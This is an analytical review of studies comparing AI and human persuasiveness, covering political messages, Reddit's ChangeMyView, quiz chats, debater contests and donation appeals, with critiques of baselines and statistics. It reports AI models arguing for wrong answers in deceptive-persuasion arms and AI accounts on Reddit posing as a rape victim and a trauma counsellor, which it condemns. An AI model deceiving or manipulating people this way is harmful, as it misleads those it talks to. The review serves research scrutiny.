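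The researchers also chose the best articles for the best-of-three figure using the same answers they then reported, so some articles came top partly by luck. If the readings were spread evenly over the 42 articles involved, each article had about 390 readers, and the share who agreed had a standard error of about 2.5 points. The top-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would then score about 2 points above the average of the three. Luck could therefore account for up to a third of the 6.3-point gain from picking the best articles. Testing the chosen articles on new readers would have shown how much of the gain was luck.

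These originals are also a weaker baseline than the label "real propaganda" suggests, since they contained typos and grammatical mistakes and only 52.4% of readers thought them well written. *Generative propaganda* compares articles about the war in Ukraine that one state-backed site published before and after it adopted AI tools, which is closer to the choice a propagandist actually faces. The same operation selected and edited both sets, so both involved human judgement.

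### Political consultants

Professional persuaders should be harder to beat. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight consultants from American political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, arguing for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 argued the same six positions at the consultants' average length of 187 words. Some of its messages imitated a Democrat or a Republican, which made no significant difference overall.

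Each of the 4,955 participants either read three messages from one kind of author or was in the no-message control group. Messages from GPT-4 with no assigned role were on average 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants' when arguing for the three statements, and 2.4 points more persuasive when arguing against them. The results look different when grouped by political side.

| Position of the message | Usual political side | GPT-4 minus consultants (pp) |
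|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | 6.3 |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.5 |

GPT-4's average lead is 4.6 points on the right-leaning messages and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones, where none of the differences is statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. Much of GPT-4's lead over "human experts" therefore comes from messages in which the consultants argued for positions they presumably reject. They didn't write less for the other side, but they may have written less convincingly. Without Republican consultants, nobody can tell whether this explains the gap or whether GPT-4 was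 unusually good at right-wing arguments.

The experiment provides good evidence about its 18 consultant messages but much weaker evidence about consultants in general, because each of the six positions had only three messages. Suppose that messages by different consultants vary in their effect with a standard deviation of 2 points. This variation alone gives an average over three messages a standard error of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points, even with thousands of readers. For the 50 amateur messages about the smoking ban, the same calculation gives 0.3 points.

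Hackenburg and colleagues add that consultants usually write slogans or speeches, so they may be unfamiliar with messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and that they normally work in teams over weeks or months. The human baseline in this study is one professional's solo draft, which is cheaper and probably worse than what a campaign would pay for. Even so, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as Democratic consultants arguing the Democratic position, a better result for AI than roughly matching amateurs.

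Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reports that AI won the newest contest with professionals, which took place in live conversation. It also cites a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies that found no significant difference between AI and humans.

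### Average texts, best texts and one-sided curation

Most of these results compare the average AI text with the average human text. That comparison suits someone who will publish the first draft they get. A campaign that tests several drafts and runs the most persuasive one cares more about the best text each source can produce, and the source that is more persuasive on average may not produce the most persuasive draft.

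Suppose, with invented numbers, that human texts on the driving charge raise support by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between texts. AI texts raise it by 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. A narrower spread for the AI is plausible if one model answers one prompt repeatedly while each human text has a different author. When effects follow a bell curve, the best of eight texts lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. That gives

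best of eight human texts: 4 + 1.42 × 2 = 6.8

best of eight AI texts: 4.5 + 1.42 × 1 = 5.9

| Comparison (invented data) | AI effect (pp) | Human effect (pp) | AI lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI, average human | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Average AI, best human | 4.5 | 6.8 | −2.3 |
| Best AI, average human | 5.9 | 4.0 | +1.9 |
| Best AI, best human | 5.9 | 6.8 | −0.9 |

The AI's lead ranges from +1.9 to −2.3 points although no text has changed. The first and last rows are both fair comparisons, but their results differ because one compares typical texts and the other compares winning ones. The two middle rows use curated texts for only one side. This is legitimate if real users would do the same, for instance if generating eight AI drafts costs pennies and commissioning eight human ones costs thousands. But then the result partly reflects the price of drafts, and a headline about who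 writes more persuasively would be misleading.

The example also assumes that someone can recognise the best text, which is difficult in practice. Bai and colleagues tested this with AI messages that people had picked from sets of five. On the smoking ban, the picked messages beat the human texts by 1.68 points, compared with 0.26 for AI messages that nobody had picked. On the weapons ban, the unpicked AI messages trailed the human texts by 0.52 points, while the picked ones drew level. None of these differences from the human texts is statistically significant. Across the two experiments, picking added an estimated 0.94 points, with an interval from just below zero to 1.88. Nobody selected among the human messages, so the picked arm compares AI writing plus human selection with unselected amateur writing. Letting the same people choose among five human messages would have made the comparison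 even.

### Reddit as the human baseline

ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members, is a ready source of human arguments. Users post an opinion with their reasons, other people try to change their mind, and the original poster awards a "delta" to a reply that made them reconsider. OpenAI and a team at the University of Zurich both used the forum to compare how persuasive AI and people are, and their results appear to differ greatly.

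For the test in its September 2024 *o1 system card*, OpenAI collected posts along with "existing persuasive human responses" and had its models reply to the posts. Human evaluators then graded the persuasiveness of the human and AI replies from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 grades in all. A model's score, which OpenAI calls a percentile, is the probability that a random reply from the model received a higher grade than a random human reply. GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, GPT-4o 78.1 and the released version of o1-preview 81.8.

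In December, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) for the finished model placed GPT-4o and the o1 models between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It noted that differences from the earlier results could be due to newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* and *Deep research system card* reported the same range in early 2025. All the models scored below the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for clearly superhuman performance.

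The graders were judging arguments against somebody else's opinion, so an argument could score well without changing anyone's mind. Bai and colleagues point out that making people think better of a message doesn't necessarily make it shift their attitudes. The percentile also ignores how far apart the grades are. A reply graded 2 beats a reply graded 1 just as a 5 does, so a high score could mean excellent AI arguments or poor human ones. By February 2025 OpenAI was reconsidering its approach, on the grounds that real influence campaigns also depend on repetition, distribution and emotional reliance. In April, with *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it moved persuasion out of the framework it uses to track severe risks.

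*Can AI Change Your View?* tested AI replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers ran AI accounts there and randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post, personalised replies also used guesses about the poster, and a third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. The generic replies won a delta 16.8% of the time, the personalised ones 18.0% and the third kind 9.0%. Human commenters won one 2.7% of the time, so the AI rates were between three and nearly seven times as high. The researchers committed a serious ethical breach by experimenting on people without their consent and letting the AI pose as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

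The human rate of 2.7% covers every comment that replied directly to a post. A comment counted as a success if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the thread below it. The forum's rules require such comments to challenge the post, so they are at least attempts to persuade. However, the human comments were not selected for quality, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts of each reply and a language model chose the best through a knockout tournament. The comparison therefore matches the third row of the invented table, which sets the best AI text against average human text. The AI's invented identities may have given it a further advantage over commenters who stuck to their real experience.

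The human replies were not randomised either. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply, while human commenters chose which posts to answer and when. The AI answered only posts that required no knowledge of events after 2023, usually within about 15 minutes. Prompt replies may reach a poster who is still reading, although the researchers report that adjusting for the delay did not change their conclusions. They also dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 out of 1,061. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta and deletions were spread evenly across the three kinds of reply, the generic rate would be about 7.6%, still nearly three times the human rate. These problems are therefore unlikely to explain all of the AI's lead over the average commenter, but they make the exact multiple unreliable.

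The researchers also ranked their AI among individual users, which produced a figure that looks comparable with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | Replies chosen as "persuasive" | All direct replies |
| AI texts | Replies from a single model | Best of 16 drafts |
| Who awards success | Evaluators grading from 1 to 5 | The person whose view is at stake |
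| What the AI ranks among | Individual replies | Users with at least 30 comments in a year |
| Result | GPT-4o at the 78th percentile | Generic replies at the 98th percentile |

The two percentiles would differ even if the AI were equally persuasive in both settings. Suppose that the quality of human and AI replies follows bell curves of equal width. If a random AI reply beats a random human reply 78.1% of the time, the average AI reply is 1.1 standard deviations better than the average human reply, which puts it at the 86th percentile of human replies. The Zurich ranking compares users by their success rates over 30 or more comments, which averages out the variation between comments by the same user. If half the variation in quality is between users and half is between comments by the same user, an AI with GPT-4o's score of 78 would rank at about the 94th percentile of users.

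The choice of human replies could widen the gap further. If the "persuasive" responses in OpenAI's test were ones that had won deltas, GPT-4o's replies were compared with the top few per cent of the forum's comments, while the Zurich AI's were compared with everyone's. When ranked among experts, defined as users who had previously earned at least 30 deltas, the Zurich team's generic replies placed slightly lower, at the 96th percentile.

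Linch attributes the Zurich result to GPT-4o and takes the gap between 78 and 98 as a sign that laboratory tests understate what AI can do. But the generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the change of ranking method could explain most of the gap, even without the effect of choosing among 16 drafts. Linch may still be partly right, because OpenAI's test did not cover the realistic threat of a persuader with no scruples and a system for selecting drafts. Testing this properly would require assigning posts at random to the AI or to human writers who could also write several drafts and post only the best.

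## Is a chatbot more persuasive than a human in live conversation?

In a live conversation, a persuader can respond to objections, which a fixed text can't do. This should help people as much as chatbots, but the live format also makes the human baseline harder to set up. Researchers have to pay people to be online at the right moment, and how persuasive those people are depends on their pay, preparation time and typing speed. A chatbot gives long, immediate replies regardless of the study's budget.

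### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and others asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether petrol would be cheaper in two weeks. A control group of 180 people took the quiz alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat, half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half with one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer (truthful persuasion) or the wrong one (deceptive persuasion). Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

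| Condition | Correct answers | Minus solo quiz (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Solo quiz | 70.2% | 0 |
| Human, truthful | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, truthful | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human, deceptive | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude, deceptive | 55.1% | −15.1 |

The main measure was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for. Compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a 7.6-point lead for Claude (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). The lead was 3.5 points in truthful persuasion and 10.3 points in deceptive persuasion.

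The human persuaders' compliance rate of 60% overstates their influence, because a quiz taker with no partner would also have chosen the answer they argued for about half the time. If she gets 70% of the questions right, her answers match 70% of those a truthful persuader would have argued for and 30% of those a deceptive one would have. Truthful and deceptive persuasion were equally common, so the average is 50%. Measured from that baseline, the humans raised compliance by about 10 points and Claude by about 17.5.

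The solo quiz is a no-message control, so its participants also spent their time differently. They could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a partner had to stay on each question for at least two minutes. If the extra time helped people remember the right answer, truthful persuasion looks more effective than it was and deceptive persuasion looks less effective. This problem does not affect Claude's lead over the human persuaders, because both groups spent the same minimum time.

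Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz. It began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while compliance with the human persuaders stayed level. A quiz with a single question would therefore have given Claude a much larger lead. The drop came mainly from deceptive questions, and people became less compliant after Claude had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong.

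Liu and colleagues presented their human baseline as stronger than earlier ones because their persuaders had money at stake. They warned that unmotivated people "may artificially inflate the AI's perceived superiority". This reasoning is sound, since people who gain nothing from persuading have little reason to try, and the comparison then reflects their lack of effort as well as the AI's ability. It's less clear that the bonus solved the problem. Each persuader received £5, and the 50 most persuasive received another £10. An average persuader therefore had a one-in-seven chance of the bonus, which made its expected value about £1.40 across ten conversations.

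The human persuaders don't appear to have made a great effort either. In the transcripts, they wrote an average of 14 words per question, spread over about two messages, while Claude wrote 70. One of them, asked to argue that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia, wrote "new Zealand sounds better". The time limit of three minutes per question may partly explain this. The result still holds for a baseline of ordinary people with a modest incentive.

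In the follow-up experiment, which had no human persuaders, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 on new participants. They compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with the humans, which is not a significant difference (p = .073). Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the 3-point gap could reflect differences between the samples as well as between the persuaders.

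### From laypeople to champion debaters

Later experiments tested newer models against better-paid and better-prepared human persuaders. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which includes the donation experiment used as an example earlier, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on a 0–100 scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI arm used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly through information. The control group had a placebo conversation with GPT-4o.

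The humans came from five groups. The random laypeople earned an hourly wage, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. Hackenburg and colleagues copied these terms from the quiz experiment. The others competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 laypeople who held 9,475 conversations in a four-round contest. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions that every group argued for.

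| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Humans minus placebo conversation (pp) | AI minus humans (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour and about £8 per conversation, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
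| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour and about £8.50 per conversation, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters (43 of the 56) | As above, plus two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's effect relative to the placebo conversation was about 12.9 points, 2.7 times that of random laypeople and 1.6 times that of elite debaters. Replacing the laypeople with debaters reduced the AI's 8.2-point lead by 3.6 points, a little under half. A weak human baseline therefore exaggerates the AI's advantage, and probably did so in the quiz, but the AI was still more persuasive than the debaters.

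It is harder to tell why some groups were more persuasive than others. Tournament winners differed from random laypeople in talent, pay and practice. Debaters differed from both groups in background and had eight paid hours to look things up. The design ranks the groups but doesn't separate the effects of these differences, so a campaign can't use the results to decide whether to spend its money on recruitment, bonuses or research time.

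The table is not a reliable scale of expertise, because the canvassers were working outside their usual medium. They had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, yet at 6.9 points they did slightly worse than the tournament winners. They normally talk to people in person about causes they know, but here they typed about policies that debaters had picked, with no practice on the platform and no paid research time. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that other groups, such as politicians or experienced salespeople, might do better. They also accept that people often persuade friends, patients or colleagues, whereas everyone in this study talked to strangers.

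The researchers built the coached debaters a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. It showed the debaters their old transcripts, how far each conversation had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' messages became 19% longer, and their conversations contained 54% more checkable factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). The study had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even this increase might have come from practice.

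The AI's lead over the debaters nevertheless fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points when each comparison uses the AI's result from the same experiment. (The table's 4.6 uses an average over three experiments.) The debaters gained about 1.0 point, and the other 0.9 came from the AI's slightly smaller effect the second time. Judging coaching by the change in the lead alone would therefore make the debaters' improvement look nearly twice as large as it was.

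A few people could be more persuasive than the AI even if humans are less persuasive on average. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers less likely to appear. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every human had been as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16. Each debater had only around 18 conversations, so the results are weak evidence about any one person, but they are fairly strong evidence that people who can beat the AI are rare in these groups.

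Another objection is that a contest of facts suits a chatbot, and that good human persuaders rely on stories, shared values and careful listening. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied on such methods more than on facts. The AI led by 6.0 points when compared with only these conversations, which were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's lead over humans among them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The ratio of the two effects had grown from 1.8 to almost 5, but only because the humans' effect was close to zero.

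### An AI held to human length and speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, averaging 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second. Such gaps are common in this research. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from the human persuaders. A participant who talks to the AI therefore reads several times as much persuasive text and waits far less time for it.

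Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much reply speed and length matter by constraining an AI on both. Their software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the prompt kept messages to an average of 55 words. The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one.

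One way to read the tie is that the constraint made the comparison fair, because a test of whether the AI chooses better points and puts them more effectively should give both sides the same space. On this reading, the AI's advantage comes from saying more, and per message it is no better than a coached champion. That is still a high standard, as the constrained AI's effect was about 9.7 points, twice that of random laypeople.

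The opposite reading is that the constraint removed the ability being tested. Speed and length are among a chatbot's abilities, and nobody using one to win votes would make it wait a minute and a half between short messages. Matching the two at human speed also handicaps only the chatbot, since humans write 54 words because they can't type much faster.

Both readings are defensible because they apply to different questions. A campaign choosing between a team of volunteers and a chatbot needs the unconstrained result, in which the chatbot beat the best human group in the study by 4.1 points. A researcher who wants to know whether models have found better arguments than people needs the constrained result, which was a tie. It would be a mistake to treat the 4.1-point lead as evidence of better arguments, or the tie as evidence that chatbots pose no more of a problem than skilled people do.

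However, the constraint did not match the AI to the debaters as closely as the tie suggests. It equalised words and seconds, but the constrained AI still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. Coaching increased the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five afterwards. If the AI made more than twice as many claims and was still only equally persuasive, either the debaters made up the difference in some other way or the extra claims in short messages had little effect.

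This matters for Hackenburg and colleagues' preferred explanation, that persuasion depends on the number of claims. They have good evidence for it. Removing the limits raised the AI's claims from about 12 to 37 per conversation, and across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, so false claims seem to persuade too. But these are comparisons between group averages, and groups that make more claims also differ in many other ways, including speed and fluency.

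The constraint also changed several things at once. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments as weaker by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, which fits the idea that the missing information mattered to them. They also enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4 points, perhaps because they spent so much of it waiting for replies. An experiment could separate the effects of length and speed by testing four versions of the AI, combining long or short messages with fast or slow replies. If short, fast messages did nearly as well as long ones, waiting would be the main handicap, and human persuaders could gain a lot from working in pairs or having prepared paragraphs to send.

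### What "more than 3x" means in the donation experiment

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

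The headline figure of "more than 3x" comes from dividing the AI's effect of 21.3 pence by the canvassers' 6.6 pence. An earlier version of the paper gave "nearly 3x", which Linch quotes.

The ratio is far less certain than either wording suggests. Its 95% interval, accounting for uncertainty in both effects, runs from about 2 to more than 10. Judging by the reported intervals, about 70% of the variance in the canvassers' estimated effect comes from the control group, which had only 341 people. If the control group had been as large as the canvassers' group and the results had been the same, the interval for the ratio would have run from about 2 to 7.

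Nor does the ratio mean that the AI collected three times as much money. The control group also had the chance to donate, and some of its members did. If they gave c pence on average, the ratio of total donations is

(c + 21.3) / (c + 6.6)

This equals 3.2 only when c is zero. The paper reports two further results that help to narrow c down. Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points, and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence. Let p be the share of the canvassers' partners who gave, and m their average gift in pence. The two gains have to add up to the AI's overall lead of 14.7 pence:

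(p + 0.06) × (m + 12.9) − p × m = 14.7

Given that nobody could give more than 100 pence and no more than 100% of people could give, the equation holds only if the canvassers raised between 28 and 59 pence per person in total, which means the control group gave between 22 and 52 pence per person. These bounds are approximate because they rest on point estimates, but they rule out a control group that gave almost nothing.

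| If the control group gave | Canvassers raised | AI raised | Ratio of total donations | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25p | 31.6p | 46.3p | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 35p | 41.6p | 56.3p | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 45p | 51.6p | 66.3p | 1.3 | 3.2 |

So the AI's partners probably gave between a quarter and a half more in total than the canvassers' partners did. The larger ratio is the right one for a charity that wants to know how much each conversation adds, since it would have received the control group's money anyway. But the control group gave as much as it did because of the experiment's setup, in which people had just received a bonus and were given a form for donating it. In door-to-door fundraising, most people give nothing if nobody knocks, so the control average would be close to zero and the two ratios would be almost equal, though nobody knows what either would be.

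The contest also compared the most persuasive model from the earlier experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 canvassers who had not been selected in a similar way. Comparing the best AI text with the average human text creates the same imbalance. It reflects a real difference, because a charity can use its best model in every conversation but not its best canvasser. However, the result doesn't show how the AI would compare with the firm's top fundraisers.

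Linch objects that gifts of fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The costs support this objection, since a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £23 at £140 an hour and here raised an extra 6.6 pence. Professional fundraisers presumably aim for larger or repeated gifts, which could require different skills. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

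### When only the stated source changes

People who talk to a chatbot usually know or suspect that it is one, so comparing it with a human persuader mixes the effect of what the AI writes with the effect of what people think of AI. Researchers can isolate the second effect by keeping the words the same and changing only who participants believe wrote them.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of authorship labels on fixed texts. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, such as paying college athletes, and 1,601 Americans each read one. The researchers told a third of the readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points after reading.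 The study had no control group that read no message, so some of that rise may come from answering the same questions twice, but this effect would be common to all three groups.

The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one (interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 larger). The AI label and no label differed by 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0). Labels therefore had no detectable effect, though a penalty of two or three points for the AI label relative to the human expert label remains possible. When Gallegos and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points (p = .063). That result deserves less weight because more people disbelieved the human label than the AI one, so the groups left after excluding them are no longer a random split.

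Conversations may work differently, since people can argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's first position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as either unable to hold a real opinion or having a fixed one, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

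Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Participants in the label experiment could not argue with a printed message, so the mechanism that Tomaino proposes could hardly operate there. The studies also compared AI with different human sources. Gallegos and colleagues used a policy expert, who has authority, while Tomaino's participants thought the alternative was someone like themselves. An AI label could easily reduce persuasion when the alternative is an expert and increase it when the alternative is a stranger.

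The evidence on conspiracy beliefs is more mixed. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* compares 185 people in an AI-label condition with 182 in a human-label condition and 187 controls. According to its full title, chatbots succeed "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI". PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which beliefs fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. People who hold such beliefs may distrust the companies behind chatbots or find it easier to back down in front of a machine, so the effect of a label could well depend on the topic.

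Asking participants whether they thought their opponent was an AI is a poor substitute for randomly labeling opponents as AI or human. In the debates of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who thought they faced an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. They may have been more open to a machine, or they may have concluded that their opponent was a machine because it argued fluently and persuaded them.

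The quiz allows a rough estimate of how much beliefs about the source could contribute to a human–AI contrast. Of the people who talked to Claude, 91% recognised it as an AI. Of those who talked to a human and gave an answer, 51% wrongly thought they had talked to an AI, a difference of only 40 percentage points. If believing that one's partner is an AI changes compliance by b points, it accounts for 0.4 × b points of Claude's lead. To explain the whole lead of 7.6 points, the belief would have to raise compliance by 19 points. Within the human group, compliance did not differ significantly between people who guessed wrong and people who guessed right. This comparison is imperfect because guesses aren't random, as the debates show, but an effect of 19 points would be hard to miss, so most of Claude's lead must come from what it wrote.

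For a clean separation, researchers need an AI that some participants take for a person. With AI-written replies under both labels and human-written replies under the human label, the full contrast splits into two parts:

declared AI − declared human = (AI's words, declared AI − AI's words, declared human) + (AI's words, declared human − human's words, declared human)

Tomaino's experiments estimate the first bracket. The second compares the words alone, but it is hard to measure in live conversation because producing 294 words in under a second would reveal that the writer is an AI. An AI could pass for a person only if it were limited to human length and speed, which would remove much of its advantage.

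This makes the tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters harder to interpret. Participants rated the constrained AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one. If people argue harder with a partner who seems human, some of the 4.2 points that the AI lost under the constraint may be due to stiffer resistance rather than to fewer facts in its messages. Testing a constrained AI that tells participants it is an AI would show how much of the loss this explains. Whether the AI should identify itself in the comparison depends on what the comparison is for, since voters will talk to self-identified AIs wherever the law requires chatbots to identify themselves.

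## Is a conversation more persuasive than a static text?

An AI held to human length and speed is only about as persuasive as a coached debater, so much of a chatbot's persuasiveness may come from how much it writes. Another way to examine this is to compare a conversation with a static message from the same model. Both argue for the same position, but the reader can't reply to the message. Most conversations also contain far more text than the message and take far longer, so a difference in persuasiveness can come from the exchange, the extra material, or both.

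Researchers also disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than static text. The largest study found that it clearly was, while a smaller one found it no more persuasive than a single message.

### Nine minutes of chat against 200 words

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain, two of which had a static arm. Participants first answered three questions about a policy position, such as reaching net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. One group then read a message of about 200 words in favour of the position, written by GPT-4o in the first experiment and by GPT-4.5 in the third. Another group discussed the position with the same model, which had instructions to persuade them. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, or continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations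 lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who read the message | 1,503 | 926 |
| People who had the conversation | 6,686 | 2,625 |
| Message minus control (pp) | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Conversation minus message (pp, 95% interval) | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |
| Reported advantage of conversation | 41% | 52% |

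Both leads are well above zero and barely change, to 3.09 and 3.44 points, if one assumes that everyone who dropped out kept their original opinion. Personalisation doesn't explain them either, because in both formats the AI had information about roughly half of the participants.

The percentages are less reliable. The 41% advantage implies that the message had an effect of about 7 points, but the reported effect is 6.1 points, which would make the advantage 48%.

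The percentages also depend on what the control groups did. In the first experiment, about four-fifths of the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, such as dogs or iPhones, and the rest read a non-political text. In the other two, the whole control group had a non-political chat with GPT-4o. Each experiment therefore measured the static message's effect by comparing people who read it with a control group in which most or all people had a conversation. If chatting with an AI about any topic makes people slightly more agreeable, the control group would get that boost but the readers would not. The comparison would then understate the message's effect and overstate the percentage advantage of conversation.

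The leads of 2.94 and 3.60 points avoid this problem because they compare the conversation directly with the message. However, they include any effect of chatting as such. To remove it, researchers can give each format its own placebo:

(persuasive conversation − placebo conversation) − (persuasive text − placebo text)

If the placebo conversation raised agreement by 1 point more than the placebo text, GPT-4o's lead would fall from 2.94 to 1.94 points. In the first experiment, 4,782 people had placebo conversations and 1,125 read a placebo text, so the two groups could be compared, but Hackenburg and colleagues combine them.

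The model was also instructed to use one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation, but was given no particular strategy for the static message. Across the three experiments, a strategy of presenting facts and evidence made conversations 2.29 points more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Some other strategies made them less persuasive, including "deep canvassing", in which the AI first draws out the other person's views. The difference in instructions could therefore have made the conversations more or less persuasive on average. For the conversations that used the facts-and-evidence strategy, a static message written under the same strategy would have been a fairer comparison.

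Much of the lead also seems to be short-lived. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first experiment again a month later. The supplement gives these effects against the control group for the people who answered both times:

| | Straight afterwards (pp) | One month later (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Static message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

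The article cites the 36% as evidence that conversation changes attitudes durably. The figure supports that claim, but the static message's effect lasted at least as well. The conversation's lead over the static message fell to 0.1 to 0.2 points, a statistically significant drop (p = .019). Judging by the reported standard errors, the interval around the remaining lead is roughly −2 to 2. Some of the original lead may have come from politeness towards a partner who had just spent nine minutes making a case, or from arguments that were still fresh.

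### Two experiments without a clear gain

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with Americans in May 2024, one about immigration (1,862 people) and one about political and social topics in schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways.

| Arm | Can the participant reply? | Does the AI know their background? | Does the AI supply arguments? |
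|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | No | Yes |
| Microtargeted message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct conversation | Yes, for six turns | Yes | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Yes, for six turns | Yes | No |

In the motivational interview, GPT-4 asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves of the other position. It had instructions not to introduce new arguments. Argyle and colleagues combined the two control arms, a message and a conversation about board games, because their results did not differ significantly. Each of the six arms had 307 to 318 people.

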